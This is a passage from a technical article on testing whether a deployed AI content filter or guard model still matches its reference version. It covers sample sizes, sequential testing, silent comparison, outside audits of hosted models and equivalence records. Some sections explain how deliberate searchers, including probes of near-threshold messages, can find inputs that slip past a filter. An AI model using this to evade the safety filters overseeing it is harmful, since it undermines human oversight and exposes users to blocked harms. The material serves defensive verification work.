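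Larger studies can support tighter tolerances. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used 62,808 evaluations to test whether surrounding code changes the measured safety of six leading chat models. Two of the three kinds of code tested were equivalent to calling the models directly, within a tolerance of 2 points fixed in advance.

### Testing more messages near the threshold

A team that tests extra messages with small margins can still estimate the overall disagreement rate, as long as it corrects for the way it chose them. In the running example, suppose that the team tests all 300 messages within 0.3 log-odds of the threshold and a random 600 of the other 9,700, and finds 40 disagreements near the threshold and none elsewhere. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives

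$$0.03\times\frac{40}{300}+0.97\times\frac{0}{600}=0.4\%.$$

The 600 other messages limit how strong a claim the team can make. Even with no disagreements among them, the disagreement rate for messages far from the threshold could be about 0.5%, which would more than double the total. Before repairs, the running example had 40 disagreements with causes other than rounding and noise. If all 40 were among the 9,700 messages, a random sample of 600 would miss all of them about 8% of the time.

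Kübler and colleagues tried a similar shortcut on 12,032 exam-style questions. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and identified 5,604 questions that it got right every time or wrong every time. Leaving these out nearly halved the test set, and the remaining questions included 86% of the changes caused by 4-bit weights. The other 14% were on questions that had looked stable. Missing those changes may not matter when testing for a decline, but a team claiming equivalence has to include a sample of the stable cases.

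### Stopping early

Testing a slow model takes a long time, so a team may want to check the results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. It can't apply the ordinary bounds after every batch, because each check gives a bad copy another chance to pass. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, accounts for these repeated checks.

The team chooses a disagreement rate it considers good, such as 0.01%, and one it considers unacceptable, such as 0.1%. After each test message, it calculates how many times as probable the results so far would be at the good rate as at the unacceptable one. It can accept the copy once this ratio reaches 20, which limits the chance of accepting a copy with the unacceptable rate to 5% (1/20), however often the team checks the results.

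With no disagreements, the ratio reaches 20 after 3,327 messages, about 11% more than the 2,995 in a fixed test. Each disagreement divides the ratio by 10, and the team needs about 2,560 more matching messages to make up for it. If the ratio falls very low, the team can stop the test early and look for the fault.

### Using earlier evidence

A Bayesian analysis combines the test results with what the team believed beforehand. If the team initially considers every disagreement rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then 2,994 matching messages give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%. This is almost the same number of messages as before, but the result is now a probability for the rate itself.

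Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian reasoning to show how little a clean test can promise. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours without failing with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A filter that has matched its reference version on 3,000 messages therefore has about an even chance of matching it on the next 3,000.

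Strong prior evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. If a team has good reason to treat its earlier knowledge as equivalent to 10,000 matching messages, 3,000 more would bring the bound down to about 3/13,000, or 0.023%. The 10,000 is hard to justify, however, because evidence about one part of the filter may not apply to the rest. For example, a proof that the rules match is no evidence about the quantized model.

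A good record with earlier conversions helps less than people might expect. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, if all of a team's *n* previous conversions succeeded, the probability that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1/12, or about 8%. Even that estimate assumes that the new conversion resembles the old ones, which may not be true if the team has changed its quantization method.

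### Very rare failures

For the most serious harms, an operator might want a missed-block rate of one in a million or lower. Aircraft software engineers faced similar demands decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

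They also examined whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the process. They fitted a trend to data from a program whose failure rate fell with each repair. From this they calculated that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from tests of a military command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear.

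Filters are in some ways easier to test than aircraft software. Aircraft software has to respond to new inputs many times a second, so testers gain little by speeding it up, while a filter team can run messages through many copies at once. Ruling out a missed-block rate of one in a million takes about 3 million blocked messages. At WildGuard's 0.744 seconds per message, testing them would take about 26 days on one processor, or less than a day on 30.

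The harder part is finding 3 million independent messages that the reference version blocks. If it blocks 1% of traffic, an operator would need about 300 million messages to get that many, and many of the blocked ones would be near-copies. For biological weapons alone, an operator may never see enough real requests. A language model could write millions of test requests, but the bound would then apply only to the kinds of requests that model tends to write.

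### People who search for failures

All these bounds apply to an average over some kind of traffic. They don't limit what can happen when somebody deliberately looks for a message that the deployed version misses. Suppose that the deployed version misses 0.1% of the messages that the reference version blocks, and that somebody tries 1,000 independent ones. The chance of finding at least one miss is

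$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

If a deployed filter disagrees with its reference version on 0.1% of inputs, someone trying random inputs has a 95% chance of finding a disagreement within 2,995 tries. A team testing the filter gets its sample size from the same calculation, because it is also looking for a first disagreement. A team that has ruled out a rate of 0.1% with 2,995 tests therefore can't expect the filter to withstand many thousands of attempts.

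People looking for a way past the filter can do better than random tries, because they can use each response to improve the next message and can reuse or share whatever works. A disagreement rate of one in a million in ordinary traffic may mean that the versions disagree every time on one type of message that ordinary users almost never send. Anyone who discovers that type can get past the filter whenever they like.

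No sample of ordinary traffic, however large, can rule out disagreements between the two filters, though a proof can for the parts of a filter that are simple enough. For the model itself, the team can deliberately search for disagreements and record its effort, including the methods and number of queries it used. A search that finds nothing supports only a claim about searches of similar skill and effort, so the team should report it separately from the average disagreement rate.

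## Checking a filter after release and from outside

Tests before release cover one configuration and one sample of traffic, and both can change within days. Operators update engines and settings, users bring new topics and languages, and a hosting company may swap a model without telling its customers. An operator can keep comparing the deployed filter with its reference version while the filter runs. A customer or researcher who sees only the service's answers has less evidence but can still detect many changes.

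### The operator's checks

**Silent comparison.** The service copies a random sample of live messages to the reference version, whose verdicts have no effect on users. Amazon tested its new authorization engine in much the same way. A separate job compares the verdicts later, so the reference version can be slow.

The sample has to include messages that the deployed version allowed, since only those can be missed blocks. It should also come from the chat system's traffic, because the filter's log leaves out any message that bypassed the filter. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 messages a day would contain about 350 messages a week that the reference version blocks. If the missed-block rate rose from 4% to 8%, the expected number of misses would go from 14 to 28 a week, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

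**Known inputs.** The team keeps a few hundred messages whose verdicts, scores and token IDs it knows, and regularly sends them through every app, region and hardware platform, as a user would. Some should be messages that the filter blocks by a wide margin, because an "allow" on one of these means the filter is broken or absent. Others should score close to the blocking threshold, where a small change in the model can change the verdict. The set should also include the shortened messages from differential testing.

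Faults that affect a small share of traffic take many attempts to find. When 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, a tester would have needed 373 separate sessions for a 95% chance of reaching one of those servers. When the share peaked at 16%, 18 sessions would have been enough. Even then, the tester would have noticed the fault only if the wrong server gave a different answer.

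The operator gives a new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and compares its errors, response times and block rate with everyone else's. This shows how the version performs under real load, but it is a poor test of equivalence because the two groups send different messages. With 10,000 messages in the small group and a block rate of 5%, chance alone can also move the measured rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a version that allowed 40 of the 500 messages the reference would block could easily go unnoticed. The operator should also keep each user on one version. If each message went to a random version, somebody could resend a blocked request until it reached the version that allowed it.

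*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives a stricter rule for updating small classifiers that act as filters. The rule allows an update only if any drop in recall and any rise in over-blocking stay within limits set in advance. The labelled messages used to check this must not be used in training the update. If every candidate fails, the operator labels more messages, up to a fixed budget. If no candidate passes by then, someone has to fine-tune the underlying classifier.

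**Missing verdicts.** An alert should go off when a route answers more messages than the filter has judged, or when a route has gone too long without a block. If a route normally blocks 5% of messages, the chance of 200 in a row without a block is about 0.004%. For a harm that the filter flags once in 100,000 messages, the absence of flags becomes suspicious only after about 300,000 messages, so sending known harmful inputs is a much faster test. The alert must not depend on the filter's own settings, because the setting behind Anthropic's eleven-month gap also switched off the classifiers' logs, according to the commentary *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026).

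The table shows which checks would have caught some of the faults described earlier.

| Fault | Silent comparison | Known inputs | Small share of traffic | Missing-verdict alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-number rule that fails before a final line break | Yes, once a user sends such a message | Yes, if the set contains one | No | No |
| 8-bit rounding | Yes | Yes, with small-margin messages | Rarely | No |
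| Start token added twice | Yes | Yes, from the token IDs | Only if the block rate moves a lot | No |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Yes, if their verdicts differ | Yes, with enough sessions | No, if both groups share the router | No |
| Errors under heavy load | Yes, if the log records errors separately | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Classifiers switched off on one platform | Yes, if the sample comes from the chat system | Yes, on the first day | No | Yes |

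### Testing a service from outside

A company that rents a guard model from a hosting service can't inspect the weights or the engine. But if the model's developer has published the weights, the company can run its own copy and compare the answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the reference model and the service, collects several answers to each, and counts how many positions in two answers hold the same token. Call that count *k*. If *y* and *y′* are two answers from the reference model and *z* and *z′* are two from the service, the distance between the models is

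$$E[k(y,y')]+E[k(z,z')]-2E[k(y,z)],$$

where *E* is the average over many pairs. If the models are the same, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from one source do, and the distance is zero. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates it.

The researchers tried the test on general language models, using 25 Wikipedia passages as prompts and continuations of up to 50 tokens. They altered the models in four ways, with three lower-precision versions and a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With an average of ten samples per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling the FP16 version from the full-precision original.

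They then tested commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Of 31 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider), 11 behaved differently from the weights Meta had released. False alarms would explain only one or two of these. Some endpoints differed more from the reference than a completely different model would have.

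A dishonest host could recognise unusual test prompts and answer only those with the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by using prompts that look like ordinary requests and sending each one only once. The tester generates many answers to each prompt locally with the reference model, then ranks the service's answer among them by how predictable its tokens are under that model. If the models match, the ranks across many prompts are spread evenly.

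#### Token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which makes testing far cheaper. The test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and compares the average log-probabilities from two periods. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test from Gao and colleagues.

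Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, but had no way to confirm them. Of the four providers they asked, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

This method would suit a hosted Llama Guard particularly well, because the log-probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" give its score directly. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. *Token Arena* (2026) uses output probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts to grade how closely each provider matches the model developer's own service.

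A host can also mix models, sending only some requests to a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes how to estimate that share from the text of the answers. *KBF* (2026) asks factual questions that a model can only just answer, and found that 7 of 28 reseller endpoints were inconsistent with the models they advertised. This test doesn't work on a filter that returns only a verdict, because the filter can't answer the questions.

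#### Test suites from the model's developer

Developers can also publish tests for the companies that host their models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks for hosts of the open Kimi models. Kimi's developers wrote them after finding widespread differences between their own service and other hosts. A host must pass the first check, which confirms that it enforces the required sampling settings, before the rest can run. Another check uses long maths answers to expose caching bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

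An earlier version of the suite exposed a faulty installation. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that the developer's own service made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests without a formatting error. The post's first test of the same family of models on vLLM produced such poor results that it describes the set-up as broken.

The developer of a guard model could do the same with a few thousand messages, their token IDs and their scores. Some of the messages should stay private so that a host can't tune its service to pass.

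### When only the verdict is visible

Many filters return only "allow" or "block", which hides most changes in the score. If the reference version blocks a message with probability *q* and the service blocks it with probability *q′*, the distance that Gao and colleagues use is 2(*q* − *q′*)² for a one-word verdict. When both versions always block the message, this distance is zero no matter how far the score has moved.

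A tester therefore needs messages close to the threshold. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach for language models that return only text. They look for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that repeated requests return a mix of both. After even a slight change, the model usually returns the same token every time. Checking five such prompts three times a day, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had replaced one of the models with an entirely different one.

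To find messages near a filter's threshold, a tester can take one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, change the first into the second a word at a time, and note where the verdict changes. In the running example, quantization has a noise scale of 0.1. If ten test messages were spread evenly within 0.1 of the threshold, each would have about a 32% chance of changing its verdict, and there would be a 98% chance that at least one changed. With randomly chosen messages, the tester would need about 750 messages for a 95% chance of seeing a change.

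The tester should send each of these messages several times before relying on them, because batching alone can change a verdict this close to the threshold. The search also looks like an attack, so the provider may block the account, and the results show how to get harmful requests past the filter.

To find out whether a filter has become weaker, the tester needs labelled messages, because a changed verdict on a borderline message doesn't show this. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) estimates how a commercial classifier's counts of right and wrong answers have shifted, using few test inputs. *TamperNN* (2019) shows how to look for tampering in a remote classifier using only the labels it returns.

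The example closest to a real filter is *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which describes a system that repeatedly sent texts to OpenAI's moderation service and several chat models during the summer of 2025. The 3,121 texts cover 421 social issues, in English and Chinese. The monitoring confirmed changes the companies had announced and found others they hadn't.

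An outsider testing a complete chat service may not know whether the filter or the chat model refused a request. The outsider can send harmless messages that the filter is known to block by mistake, because the chat model would normally answer them. If the service starts answering them, the filter has probably changed or stopped running.

### Labels that changed overnight

A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same, and testing on a single day can miss this. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested general language models that judge whether a document meets a requirement. Each answer includes a label such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", which resembles a filter's verdict. Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments five times on each of two days in October 2026. Twelve of the deployments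 changed at least one label.

On each day, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave every prompt the same label in all five runs. But between the two days, one label changed on one of Google's two platforms and two changed on the other. The full text of the answers also varied much more between days than within a day, which suggests that something had changed in the service, though Suzuki could not find out what. Five matching runs are weak evidence of stability because they rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

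As a control, Suzuki ran the open model Gemma 4 31B on a private server with batch-invariant kernels. All 700 outputs over the two days matched their counterparts byte for byte. In a separate test, Suzuki sent the prompts from eight sources at once. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs matched the earlier ones, but the run took 18% longer. With it off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the label varied on 5.

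Even with batch invariance, other changes to the setup altered some labels. In a larger experiment with 776 assessments, moving to another type of GPU changed 30 of the 650 labels for which the prompt was identical on both types. Reducing the number of prompt tokens the engine processes in one step changed 6 to 8 of the 776 labels, but only when several assessments ran at once.

Suzuki's company sells the assessment system that supplied the control, and nobody outside the company has repeated the work. Still, an outside test should be run on several days, and an operator should record the GPU type and engine settings along with the model's name.

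### When the model beneath the filter changes

Some filters are probes, which take as input another model's internal representation of the text, called an *embedding*, instead of the text. When that model changes, the probe receives different numbers for the same message, even if nobody has changed the probe.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this with classifiers that detect toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models. They trained each classifier on the original embeddings, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

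The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of their wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who watched only confidence scores could easily have missed the failure.

The noise was larger than the paper's description suggests. The paper gives the change as about one degree of rotation, but its main formula adds separate noise to each of the embedding's 896 or more numbers. At the stated noise level of 0.02, the total noise is about 0.6 times the length of the original embedding, which rotates it by roughly 31 degrees. The researchers also caution that real updates may shift embeddings differently. The experiment shows that a frozen classifier can fail without warning, but not how often ordinary updates cause this.

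*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests real updates by keeping a classifier and its threshold fixed and comparing the share of harmless prompts it blocks before and after the underlying model changes. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with its instruction-following version changed this share by less than a factor of two. Fine-tuning for safety shifted it more than a similar amount of general fine-tuning did. Updates meant to make a chat model safer may therefore be the most likely to disrupt its filter.

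A team with this kind of filter should repeat the comparison after every update to the underlying model, as it would after a new conversion. Llama Guard has its own weights, so updating the chat model doesn't change the filter's score for a given text. But the chat model's responses may change, and the filter will then be scoring text unlike the text in its tests.

### The equivalence record

In an equivalence record, a team states which two versions it compared, how it compared them and what it found, so that someone else can decide whether the result still applies to the running filter.

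In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) makes a similar request of regulators. He argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested, so laws such as the EU AI Act should require evaluations to name the deployed configuration. At present, a developer can evaluate a model at full precision and then release a much smaller version.

The paper *QuantiBias* shows why a label such as "2-bit" isn't enough. One "2-bit" version of Qwen3.6-27B uses 2.79 bits per weight because parts of the model keep a higher precision. Across the paper's conventional quantized files, the true figure was 11% to 40% above the label. (In the paper, the range of three to 14 times describes how much quantization shrinks a model, not how much labels understate compression, as the article says.) The same file can also run at different precisions, depending on the software.

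The record should also state what the tests covered. In Ferrara's experiments, the quantized Qwen models refused about 98% of directly harmful requests, but a separate AI judge found stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers to open questions. That share was roughly the same at every level of compression the judge scored, so it is poor evidence that quantization caused the problem. The results still show that a model can pass the usual safety tests and fail on something they leave out.

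For a filter, the record could have the following entries. A hash of each file lets anyone check that it hasn't changed.

| Entry | What to record | What voids the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version | Hashes of weights, code, rules and policy text, with the original evaluation | Any edit, which also requires a new evaluation |
| Deployed weights | Hash, conversion method and measured bits per weight | A new conversion, even with the same label |
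| Text handling | Versions of the rules, regex library, Unicode tables, tokenizer and template | An update to any of them |
| Engine and hardware | Engine version, all settings, driver, and type and number of GPUs | A new engine version, setting, driver or GPU type |
| Decision and action | Threshold, wrapper, time limit and response to errors | A change to any of them |
| Routes | Every app, region and host that must use the filter | A new route or exemption |
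| Underlying model, if the filter reads its embeddings | Exact version | Any update |
| Tests | Source and number of messages by language and harm category, tolerances, the date the team set them, and any deliberate search for disagreements | Traffic in a language or on a subject outside the tests |
| Results | Noise floors, missed and new blocks with upper bounds, proofs with their assumptions, and unresolved differences | A live comparison outside the tolerance, or an unexplained change on a known input |

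The team doesn't always have to repeat every test when a result is voided. If a new tokenizer library produces identical token IDs for all the test messages, the team can usually keep its results for the model. Suzuki's system makes this comparison easier by saving a hash of the output at every stage. After the move to another GPU, the hashes showed that text extracted directly from the files was unchanged, but some text read from scanned pages was different.

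The service can go back to the last approved version while the team repeats the comparison. If the log also includes the record's identifier with each verdict, the team can later find every message that an unapproved version checked.
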